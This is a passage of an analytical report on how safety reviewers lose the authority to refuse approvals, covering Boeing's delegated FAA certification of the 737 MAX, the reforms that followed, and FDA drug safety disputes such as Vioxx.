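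Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists too many questions. An international panel of regulators later found that unit members could contact the FAA office only for narrow technical clarifications, which prevented "free communication" of their concerns. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers in the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The FAA can still remove a reviewer for poor work, but it rarely does, and one case took more than three years.

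The FAA meant to have its own staff review new or safety-critical features. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including safety documents on MCAS that it had at first kept for itself. The FAA could still refuse the certificate, but Boeing held more and more of the knowledge the FAA needed to decide.

In February 2016 a unit member complained in an internal email that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed test plans while others gave no detail. The unit member wrote that there was therefore "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting" and called this a "crisis in confidence".

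### The A320neo and the price of a simulator

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told staff he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion for an entirely new aircraft.

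Airlines would save money if pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without training in a simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA was still questioning this and did not provisionally agree until 2016. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 replied "Boeing will not allow that to happen" when colleagues raised the possibility of a simulator requirement.

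The company also rewarded people who protected the schedule and the training goal. It gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the lighter training, and gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight for keeping to schedule. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, called it an "excitement generator", though he agreed that it also reminded staff of the schedule. Plenty of well-run projects have something similar. The Southwest contract is much stronger evidence of pressure, because it put a price on one particular safety decision.

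The training goal affected how Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees worried that presenting it as a new function could lead to a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member agreed. In 2020 a Boeing lawyer replied that the team had simply decided to keep using the name MCAS, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that, according to the meeting's record, the name was for internal use.

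Boeing also sought an exception from a newer rule on cockpit alerts, arguing that compliance was impractical. In a 2012 presentation, it asked finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story" and said the plan needed "buy-in" from the unit members, treating them as people to win over even though they were supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA granted the exception.

### What happened to objections inside Boeing

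In February 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed giving the MAX synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed to check against the measured one. Boeing's 787 already had it. Management rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to a simulator training requirement, and the matter never went outside Boeing. Companies often turn down optional equipment, and cost can be a fair reason. Avoiding training is harder to defend as a reason, because it counts against any safety feature that pilots would have to learn about.

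On 17 December 2015 a unit member asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The aircraft still went into service with MCAS dependent on one sensor. The question apparently never reached Teal. He told the House committee that he did not know MCAS relied on one sensor when he approved a redesign of it three months after the email.

That redesign gave MCAS more power over the tail at low speeds, and Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if components failed. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group agreed, unaware of the redesign. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their flights, but they did not tell the other FAA offices. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated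 the approval and the request.

On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly counteracted the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft (adjust the tail so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant effort). A unit member raised concerns about the repeated activation and about the effect of false sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". The unit member's concerns never reached the FAA. After the same flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight the system and end up badly out of trim, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

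Boeing already had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly to an unexpected MCAS activation. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing engineers repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four unit members knew about it, and none of them told the FAA. Boeing says no rule required it to share the documents.

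Of these cases, only the synthetic airspeed decision looks much like an override. The MCAS questions seem to have gone no further than colleagues. Teal said he had relied on his engineers' advice, though he did not supervise any of them: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". A board that asked for a list of overrides on the MCAS design might therefore have received an empty list. The emails contain no threats, and the test pilots may have sincerely believed that an airline crew would handle the problem.

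In August 2017 Boeing found that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. A unit member agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash. The FAA's acting head later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. By agreeing to the delay, the unit member had in effect waived that requirement on the FAA's behalf without the agency's knowledge.

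In May 2017, days before the first delivery, Boeing suspended all MAX flights because its engine maker had warned of possible defects in a batch of parts. The suspension lasted less than a week. It is only weak evidence that doubts about MCAS could also have led to a suspension, because a suspect batch of parts is easier to act on than a colleague's doubt about software.

### Overrides at the FAA

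FAA specialists did not depend on Boeing for their pay, and they usually left a record when they objected. The House committee describes three cases in which FAA managers did not follow their own experts' advice. None of the three caused the MAX crashes.

The earliest case concerned the lithium batteries of the Boeing 787. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in steel in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which chose to install them without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container for the batteries.

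The dispute over the MAX concerned the cable that controls the rudder. Manufacturers must minimise the danger from fragments of a broken engine. In 1989, such fragments cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died. In 2016, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree, which triggered a formal safety review. An expert panel concluded in January 2017 that the managers' approach did not meet the minimum the rules required, and the board overseeing the review agreed. The responsible manager replied that the certification had followed all rules and procedures, and the FAA approved the aircraft two months later. By the committee's count, at least 18 FAA officials, including four managers, had recommended otherwise. The committee accepts that managers may overrule specialists, but objects that these managers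 gave no "substantive and persuasive rebuttal".

The third case moved much faster. In late 2018 Boeing decided that the 787 did not need the copper foil that protected part of its wing from lightning. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, because its experts feared that lightning could ignite the fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision on 1 March. Building before approval shifts the burden of proof to the regulator without any change in the rules. One FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing was gaming the system, since by then it could argue that a refusal would mean scrapping finished wings at a cost of millions.

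A staff survey that the FAA commissioned after the crashes suggests that such appeals were familiar. One respondent wrote that companies "keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". In the Moody's case, a banker similarly telephoned a senior manager to complain about three analysts. Of the survey's respondents, 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report them, though 69% said they were comfortable raising concerns. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, while the agency was under heavy public criticism, so the percentages may not represent the whole workforce.

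An outsider can at least use the FAA's records to count who objected, read the reasons and see who decided. The FAA would probably have looked worse than Boeing in a comparison of recorded overrides, partly because its specialists had a formal way to refuse.

### The survey of November 2016

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. Of the respondents, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the results from a whistleblower. In one passage, it writes that the 39% had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure.

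These percentages cover only the employees who chose to answer their employer's questions about itself. They may be too low if frightened staff kept quiet, or too high if people with a grievance were more likely to respond. Even so, the 29% is a reason to distrust a low number of formal complaints, since some people under pressure would not have complained.

Boeing titled its presentation of the results "Undue Pressure: Key Learnings and Next Steps", so someone evidently intended to act on them. But when the committee's staff interviewed Teal and Leverkuhn in 2020, both said they knew of the survey and did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

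Even before the survey, the FAA's enforcement investigations had found unit members representing Boeing's interests instead of the agency's. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the two most senior people in Boeing's unit were not to "advocate" for the company. The agency sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on unit members in June 2019 and March 2020. Claims Journal reported that Boeing replied that it took all such allegations "very seriously", investigated them and imposed corrective action where warranted.

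### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson was a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager for the 737, to ask for a meeting about safety. Pierson wrote that schedule pressure was harming quality control, that "all my internal warning bells are going off", and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft.

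The meeting took place five weeks later. Pierson, a retired naval officer, testified that he told Campbell the military would temporarily halt production if it had problems like these. According to Pierson, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production and brought back retired employees to keep the lines moving.

Pierson's warning was about production, not MCAS. The Indonesian crash three months later does not confirm it, because the faulty sensor on that aircraft was a refurbished part that an airline mechanic had fitted the day before. The episode is better evidence about stop authority than about the cause of either crash. Pierson, a senior supervisor, raised a serious concern in writing and waited five weeks for a conversation while the production line kept running. By his account, the answer he received did not address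 whether he was right about the defects.

### A compliant aircraft

In January 2019, between the two crashes, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing began reviewing how it had certified MCAS. It was the agency's first detailed analysis of the system. The draft of 8 February concluded that the review "did not reveal any noncompliances" and that nothing required corrective action, although it mentioned some of the assumptions Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. The FAA never finished the report. It told the Transportation Department's inspector general that managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

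Two months before that draft, the FAA had estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the MAX fleet. That estimate and the draft's finding that the design was compliant could both be correct, since the draft only compared the design and its approval with the rules.

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure largely accepts this, and concludes that the regulations were therefore inadequate. It also acknowledges that unit members did not always break a rule when they failed to inform the FAA. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the process more favorably. All the experts it consulted said that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked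 on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because treating the aircraft as a version of the old 737 had exempted it from many newer safety rules.

If the engineer is right, the compliance record was clean partly because fewer rules applied. The record also could not show that a unit member had lost influence. Boeing answered the concerns raised in June 2016 by finding that no requirement had been violated, which put the burden of proof on the person who had raised them. New software often does things that no existing rule covers, so a reviewer who can stop a design only by citing a broken rule has little power over it.

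Boeing's internal design requirements were stricter. They stated that MCAS must "not interfere with dive recovery", but the committee concluded that it had interfered in both crashes.

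## Boeing after the reforms: authority on paper and in practice

After the two crashes, Boeing and Congress made extensive formal changes to protect the unit members who act for the FAA from the rest of the company. An outside panel then spent a year examining how much those changes had affected the engineers.

### The repairs of 2019 to 2022

In 2019 Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee and decided that all engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. The company also launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports about safety and quality, and later told members of the certification unit they could use it to report undue pressure. From 2020 the board could reclaim bonuses from executives who broke safety rules or negligently supervised someone who did. In 2021 Boeing separated the office that runs the certification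 unit from the design engineers and the business divisions. In 2022 it set up an ombudsperson programme, which gave unit members a neutral person to consult about problems at work.

The US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), which Congress enacted in December 2020, imposes a personal civil penalty on a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft who interferes with a unit member's certification work. Interference means "blatant or egregious statements or behavior, such as harassment, beratement, or threats", or giving the unit member other duties that conflict with the certification work. A manager who quietly gives a strict engineer a mediocre appraisal would be hard to catch under that definition. The unit member must report interference to an office at Boeing, which investigates and then sends the FAA the complaint and its findings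 together.

### How the expert panel tested them

The same Act ordered an outside review, the *Expert Review of Organization Designation Authorizations for Transport Airplanes*, and gave the FAA 30 days to convene a panel. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late. It had unusual powers to enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview staff if a majority of members agreed. The 24 seats went to people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other companies with delegated powers, along with independent experts and a lawyer. A finding needed the support of ten members and a recommendation needed eighteen.

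The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. (Organization Designation Authorization is the FAA's name for its delegation programme.)

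The panel required Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety, so missing evidence counted against the company. The report usually refers to "some" unit members without giving a number. Readers therefore can't tell how common a problem was, or whether things had improved since Boeing's own 2016 survey. Some interviewees also said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

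Some of the reforms had worked. The panel concluded that the restructured unit left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, and that Boeing was communicating the unit members' independence effectively. FAA staff and unit members had a good working relationship, with far less restricted contact than when the FAA certified the MAX. They worked closely enough that the FAA sometimes asked unit members for information outside their role, which the panel wanted to stop.

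### What the board could have checked itself

The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures to protect the unit's decisions were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the measures. Any director could have asked the same question at a board meeting and learned the same thing from the lack of an answer. Without such data, Boeing would have had trouble noticing if the measures had failed, though the lack of data does not show that they had. When the company did track something, it tended to track activity. For safety training, it counted the employees who had completed the course but did not test what they had learned.

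Two conflicts of interest were also visible in Boeing's procedures. First, managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could be assigned to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. The panel cites no case in which a manager abused this role, but some employees hesitated to report concerns because of it. Second, in the annual audit of each engineer in the unit, the company supervisor who controlled the engineer's pay and career helped judge their work for the FAA.

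Boeing had detailed procedures for assessing the safety of product decisions, but none for identifying which business decisions affect safety. This was a serious gap because the company had already made such a business decision when it promised Southwest Airlines a discount.

Boeing's board knew how much safety counted in executive pay because it had approved and published the formula. Product safety made up a third of an operational score that had a weight of 15%. In 2022 it contributed 5 percentage points to an annual award of 116% of target, or about 4% of the award. This figure is weak evidence about stop authority because it leaves out the board's power to reclaim bonuses and the long-term awards, which required executives to complete safety training. Raising the percentage might not help reviewers. If the safety score depends on the number of reported problems, executives can improve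 it by discouraging reports.

The change in Boeing's safety policy is even weaker evidence. In August 2023, the company replaced the April 2022 version's "we make safety our top priority" with "safety is our foundation". Seven months earlier, the FAA had proposed that manufacturers adopt a code of ethics naming safety as their highest priority. A director could reasonably have asked why Boeing was moving away from that wording, but the wording doesn't determine whether an engineer can refuse a design. The panel acknowledged that it may be hard to regulate how a company puts such a phrase into practice.

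Between 2022 and 2023 Boeing revised its main safety management manual, and the only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite". A director who wants to know whether a revision described this way has removed someone's power to object has to compare the two versions line by line.

Personnel records would have shown that experienced unit members were leaving and that Boeing was not replacing them, which was a major concern in the panel's interviews. But many senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic, the whole industry found recruitment difficult, and the FAA had a similar problem. Departures alone are therefore poor evidence that reviewers have lost authority. They can still cause a loss of authority later, because the remaining experts take on more of the delegated work and have less time to train newcomers, who then have less experience to rely on in an argument with a design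 team.

### What it took interviews to learn

On the organisation chart, engineers in the unit had new supervisors, but some told the panel that they had little or no contact with them and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures also still described the old structure. This alone would be weak evidence, because companies often reorganise faster than they rewrite manuals. The engineers' accounts are much stronger evidence because, for these engineers, the central reform had not happened. A board could have easily discovered this by asking a dozen engineers which supervisor had last discussed their work with them.

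The panel also learned that refusing could still harm a career. It said managers could still retaliate through salary and furlough ranking, the order in which employees lose work during cutbacks. Some unit members described changes in their leaders' behaviour and reassignments they had not requested. Managers reassign people for many legitimate reasons, and Moody's also had a respectable explanation for moving its lawyers. Someone with access to the records could check for retaliation by comparing the later pay and assignments of unit members who had refused approvals with those of similar colleagues who had not.

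Employees doubted that Boeing's Speak Up system was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns raised that way, so the board could learn very little from a fall in the number of Speak Up reports. Employees who did file a report did not consistently hear the outcome, which gave them less reason to file another.

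The new protections also made some unit members and other engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, and people sometimes perceived a heated technical discussion as interference. A rise in interference complaints could therefore reflect more pressure, more caution about ordinary disagreement, or more trust in the complaints process.

FAA employees described another problem that protection inside Boeing could not solve. In some disputes, they said, Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Boeing was a party to these agreements, so its board could have asked for a list of them. A list limited to decisions by Boeing's managers would have missed them.

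### The door plug and the pressured sign-off

On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. None of the 177 people on board was seriously injured. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, as well as ineffective FAA inspections and audits. At a hearing later in 2024 (*Senate Hearing 118-730*), a senator cited news reports that the FAA had since identified 97 instances at Boeing where products did not meet its standards. These were production failures, so they provide little evidence about whether a reviewer could have refused to approve an aircraft.

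In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that it had found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA did not say whether the unit member gave in. The announcement covers violations between September 2023 and February 2024, when the portal, the ombudsperson and the law against interference were all in place.

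One case cannot show how often interference happened. But this case reached the FAA, unlike the concerns about MCAS that a unit member raised in 2016. That is a reason not to treat a recorded case of interference as purely bad news, since a company where nobody reports pressure would have a cleaner record.

The FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for this case and many other violations. The others included hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing and a supplier, and Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for approval. Boeing replied that it was reviewing the penalties and continuing to strengthen its safety culture (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations*, 2025). The company paid in full in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, when BNN Bloomberg reported it in *Boeing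 paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated Boeing, called the fine inadequate because the company could absorb it as a cost of doing business.

### What the FAA returned to Boeing

After the door plug failure, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan. According to the FAA Administrator's testimony, published by the US Department of Transportation, the plan had to address the panel's recommendations, and Boeing delivered it on 30 May 2024. The FAA also required Boeing to have a safety management system, a structured routine for finding hazards and checking that the fixes work. Boeing had pledged to implement one in a 2015 settlement, but the panel found it still incomplete more than eight years later.

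In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking their completion. Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The 2020 Act also required the FAA to report to Congress within a year on the status of each recommendation it accepted and on whether Boeing could safely perform its delegated work.

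Meanwhile, the FAA was returning powers to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a new aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years. That September, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that, over eight months, findings about production quality had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it returned the work to Boeing in full.

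Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA is a good way to look for pressure on reviewers. If Boeing's inspectors had been letting defects through to protect deliveries, they would probably have reported fewer findings in their weeks than the FAA did in its own. But everyone knew whose week it was, and Boeing had a strong reason to behave well while the FAA was comparing results. The test also covered only the end of production, so it could not show whether an engineer in the unit could now delay a new design. The announcement does not mention the panel's recommendations.

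The FAA has kept more of the work on new designs than it did for the original MAX. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It approved the larger MAX 10 in October, after safety reviews that OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) describes as extensive.

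Boeing is still under pressure to deliver aircraft. Funk reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026) that the FAA raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 a month to 47 over about a year. In November 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

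The same month, Boeing told employees that it would cut its commercial aircraft workforce by about 5%, according to KIRO 7's *Boeing to cut commercial airplane workforce by about 5% amid production setbacks* (2026). The engineers' union expects layoff notices on 9 December. Aero Crew News' *Boeing Won't Say Whether More Commercial Layoffs Will Follow December Round* (2026) reports that, according to the union, the company would not say whether more cuts will follow. It is unclear whether the layoffs will affect unit members, but the panel had warned about this kind of decision.

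Boeing's board could check for retaliation by comparing how many engineers were laid off after refusing an approval with how many would be expected by chance. If 40 unit members had recently refused an approval and 5% of staff were laid off at random, about two of the 40 would lose their jobs, and the chance of eight or more doing so would be less than one in a thousand. Real layoffs aren't random, so the board would have to compare these engineers with colleagues of similar seniority and specialism. It would also need a list of who had refused which approvals.

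## Drug safety reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work for a regulator, not for the drug's manufacturer. The manufacturer must persuade them that a new drug is safe and effective, and nobody at the agency earns a bonus when the drug sells well. The reviewers still face pressure from industry fees, review deadlines, patients who want treatments sooner, and politicians.

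In 1992, Congress introduced fees that drug companies pay the FDA to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency aims to decide on applications by set dates. By 2002, it was supposed to complete 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. Patients benefited from faster approvals. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 19 in 2001, according to *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), a review by the health department's Office of Inspector General.

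The fees also affected which work the agency could fund. *A Culture of Safety* (2007), part of an outside review the FDA had commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, states that until 2002 none of the fee money could pay for monitoring drugs already on the market. The FDA reported to Congress every year on whether it had met its speed targets, but it had no such targets for monitoring. According to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, by 2005 the Office of New Drugs, which approved drugs, had 715 staff, while the Office of Drug Safety, which watched for harm afterwards, had 106.

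Some of the pressure on the FDA favors caution. Congress usually investigates the agency for approving drugs it should have rejected, and seldom for failing to approve good ones. Industry critics argued for years that this made the agency too slow.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx mainly for arthritis. David Graham, the associate director for science in the Office of Drug Safety, presented the evidence against it to the Senate Finance Committee in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), seven weeks after Merck withdrew it.

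Before approval, a Merck study found nearly seven times the normal risk of heart attack at a low dose of Vioxx. The label did not mention heart attacks. Graham doesn't give the number of cases in that study, and a few cases can produce a large ratio by chance. But in November 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial found five times as many heart attacks among patients on high-dose Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck replied that Vioxx was safe and that naproxen protected the heart.

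The FDA's safety staff were also unsure whether Vioxx caused heart trouble. In 2001 they analysed reports of heart trouble among users and concluded that the reports could not establish a cause, since many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway (GAO describes the analysis). In 2002 one outside study found double the risk at high doses, and another found that naproxen made no difference to heart attacks, which weakened Merck's explanation. The FDA changed the label about 18 months after VIGOR but did not put the heart risk in the "Warnings" section. Graham says the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

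Graham had meanwhile begun a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group. It covered the records of 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. High-dose Vioxx was associated with 3.7 times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death of a rival drug, Celebrex, and low-dose Vioxx with 1.5 times the risk.

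In August 2004 he prepared a conference poster concluding that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the poster. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested by email that he change his conclusions because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. This reverses the usual order, in which a safety study helps the agency decide whether to issue a warning.

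The same month, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. At a meeting on 22 September, a senior manager from Graham's office called his study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later, after another of its own trials linked the drug to a doubling of heart risk.

Managers had some scientific grounds for caution. Graham's study was observational and had not yet been peer reviewed. It compared patients whose doctors had chosen their drugs, so the patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Neither limitation explains why the conclusion had to match the agency's existing plans. Managers could also have weighed Graham's track record. He had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs during his career, and ten of them were off the market by 2004.

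Graham said that after the withdrawal, senior managers still had not cleared his full paper, although a leading journal had accepted it. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* cites a Washington Post report that FDA managers had made anonymous calls to a whistleblower protection group to discredit him. At the hearing, the FDA was partly conciliatory. Sandra Kweder, the deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, pointed to a five-step plan to strengthen drug safety, HealthDay reported. She also agreed that an independent drug safety office was worth considering, according to the Pink Sheet's *“Independent” Drug Safety Office Is Goal Of Senate Vioxx Investigation*.

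Graham applied the risks in Merck's trials to national use of Vioxx and estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and cardiac deaths in the United States. His own study implied a figure of nearly 28,000, which would still make the delay very harmful.

### An office that could advise but not act

Graham's office could not have restricted Vioxx even if every manager had welcomed his findings. It advised the Office of New Drugs, which had approved the drug and also decided what to do about it afterwards. The people weighing a warning might therefore have to admit that they had been wrong to approve the drug. According to the Institute of Medicine, the safety office's only formal authority was to excuse companies from certain reporting requirements.

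So Vioxx is more useful as an example of how weak authority looks from inside than as a clear case of erosion, because the safety office had little authority to lose. The office did not keep track of the safety actions its staff recommended, so when GAO asked for a summary of those from 2004, it could not supply one. Staff described their reports as falling into a "black hole". The head of the Office of New Drugs acknowledged that his staff probably did not explain why they had rejected a recommendation. Eight people had directed the safety office or its predecessors in ten years, four of them only as acting directors.

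The safety office's main surveillance division completed about 600 safety reports in the 2004 fiscal year but had started only 7% of them itself. The Office of New Drugs had requested 71%, and its share had been growing. That could mean the safety staff were losing their independence, or that their colleagues had come to value their help.

A dispute over Arava, an arthritis drug, shows why the FDA's decisions should be judged separately from how it reaches them. In 2002 safety staff recommended withdrawing the drug because they believed it caused liver failure. Their division director agreed, but the two directors above him did not. A panel of senior FDA staff then examined 16 cases and judged that Arava had probably caused only two, and outside liver specialists found no definite case. These were respectable reasons to overrule the safety staff. But when an advisory committee of outside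 experts met in March 2003, the Office of New Drugs presented its own analysis and did not let the safety staff present theirs. The committee voted unanimously that Arava's benefits outweighed its risks, and it may well have been right, but it had not heard the objection from the staff who raised it.

Something similar happened in February 2004 with antidepressants for children. A safety reviewer had concluded that the drugs were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and wanted the FDA to discourage the use of all but one of them while it investigated further. The Office of New Drugs thought the companies had classified the cases inconsistently and would not let him present his analysis to the advisers. The heads of that office and of the FDA's drug centre later told GAO that stopping him from presenting had been a mistake.

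Graham's broader complaint was about the burden of proof. A company has to show that its drug works before approval, usually to a conventional standard of statistical significance. Once a drug was approved, he said, the agency treated it as safe until somebody proved harm to the same standard. He compared this to leaving the umbrella at home until the chance of rain reaches 95%. The problem he described is real, though the comparison is imprecise because a significance test doesn't give the probability that a drug is harmful.

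A drug that raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5% would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks if a million people took it for a year. A one-year trial with 2,000 people on the drug and 2,000 on a placebo would have only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 8,000 people in each group. Until 2007, the FDA generally could not order a company to run such a trial once the drug was on sale. Congress gave it wider powers that year, as GAO had suggested.

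The FDA called GAO's conclusions reasonable, though it disputed the word "consultant", saying that it considered the two offices equal partners and that they cooperated in the vast majority of cases. But managers told the Institute of Medicine's committee that the safety office lacked qualified staff and analytical sophistication, and that its conflict with the Office of New Drugs was a squabble. If the safety office was that weak, managers had reason both to discount its advice and to strengthen the office.

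### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline can weaken a reviewer's authority even when no one overrules them. A reviewer who raises a new concern in the ninth month of a ten-month review must either rush the analysis or make the agency miss its deadline.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether this affects the drugs that reach patients. They compared how often serious safety problems later emerged in drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline and in drugs it approved at other times. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" of the boxed warnings that mark a drug's most serious risks, but said the FDA's records were also missing many.

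The correction weakened the result but did not eliminate it. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages correspond to roughly 13 and 11 drugs. If approval timing had made no difference, one would expect six or seven of those 24 drugs to be in the near-deadline group.

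The comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline had passed, which were also slow to review. This weakens the alternative explanation that difficult drugs both take longer to review and are more likely to cause trouble later. Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger follow-up in 2012, which Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting errors in the data and adjusting for other differences between the drugs, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so neither side was disinterested. The link between deadlines and unsafe drugs is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile.

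Comparing withdrawals before and after the introduction of fees is even less conclusive. The Institute of Medicine cites an earlier GAO analysis in which the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety fell from 4.39% in the late 1980s to 1.56% in the mid-1990s, then rose to 5.34% by 2000. There were only 15 withdrawals in those 16 years, so one or two drugs could change the rate substantially.

Preparing an advisory committee meeting takes about two months, and FDA managers said review deadlines could discourage them from holding one. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA's drug centre held 40 such meetings on new applications in 1998 and 23 in 2001. Companies had also submitted fewer applications, but the estimated share of approved drugs that went to a committee still fell, from 19% to 12%. These meetings are mostly public, so when the FDA skips one, outsiders lose a chance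 to hear a disagreement.

### What reviewers told the surveys

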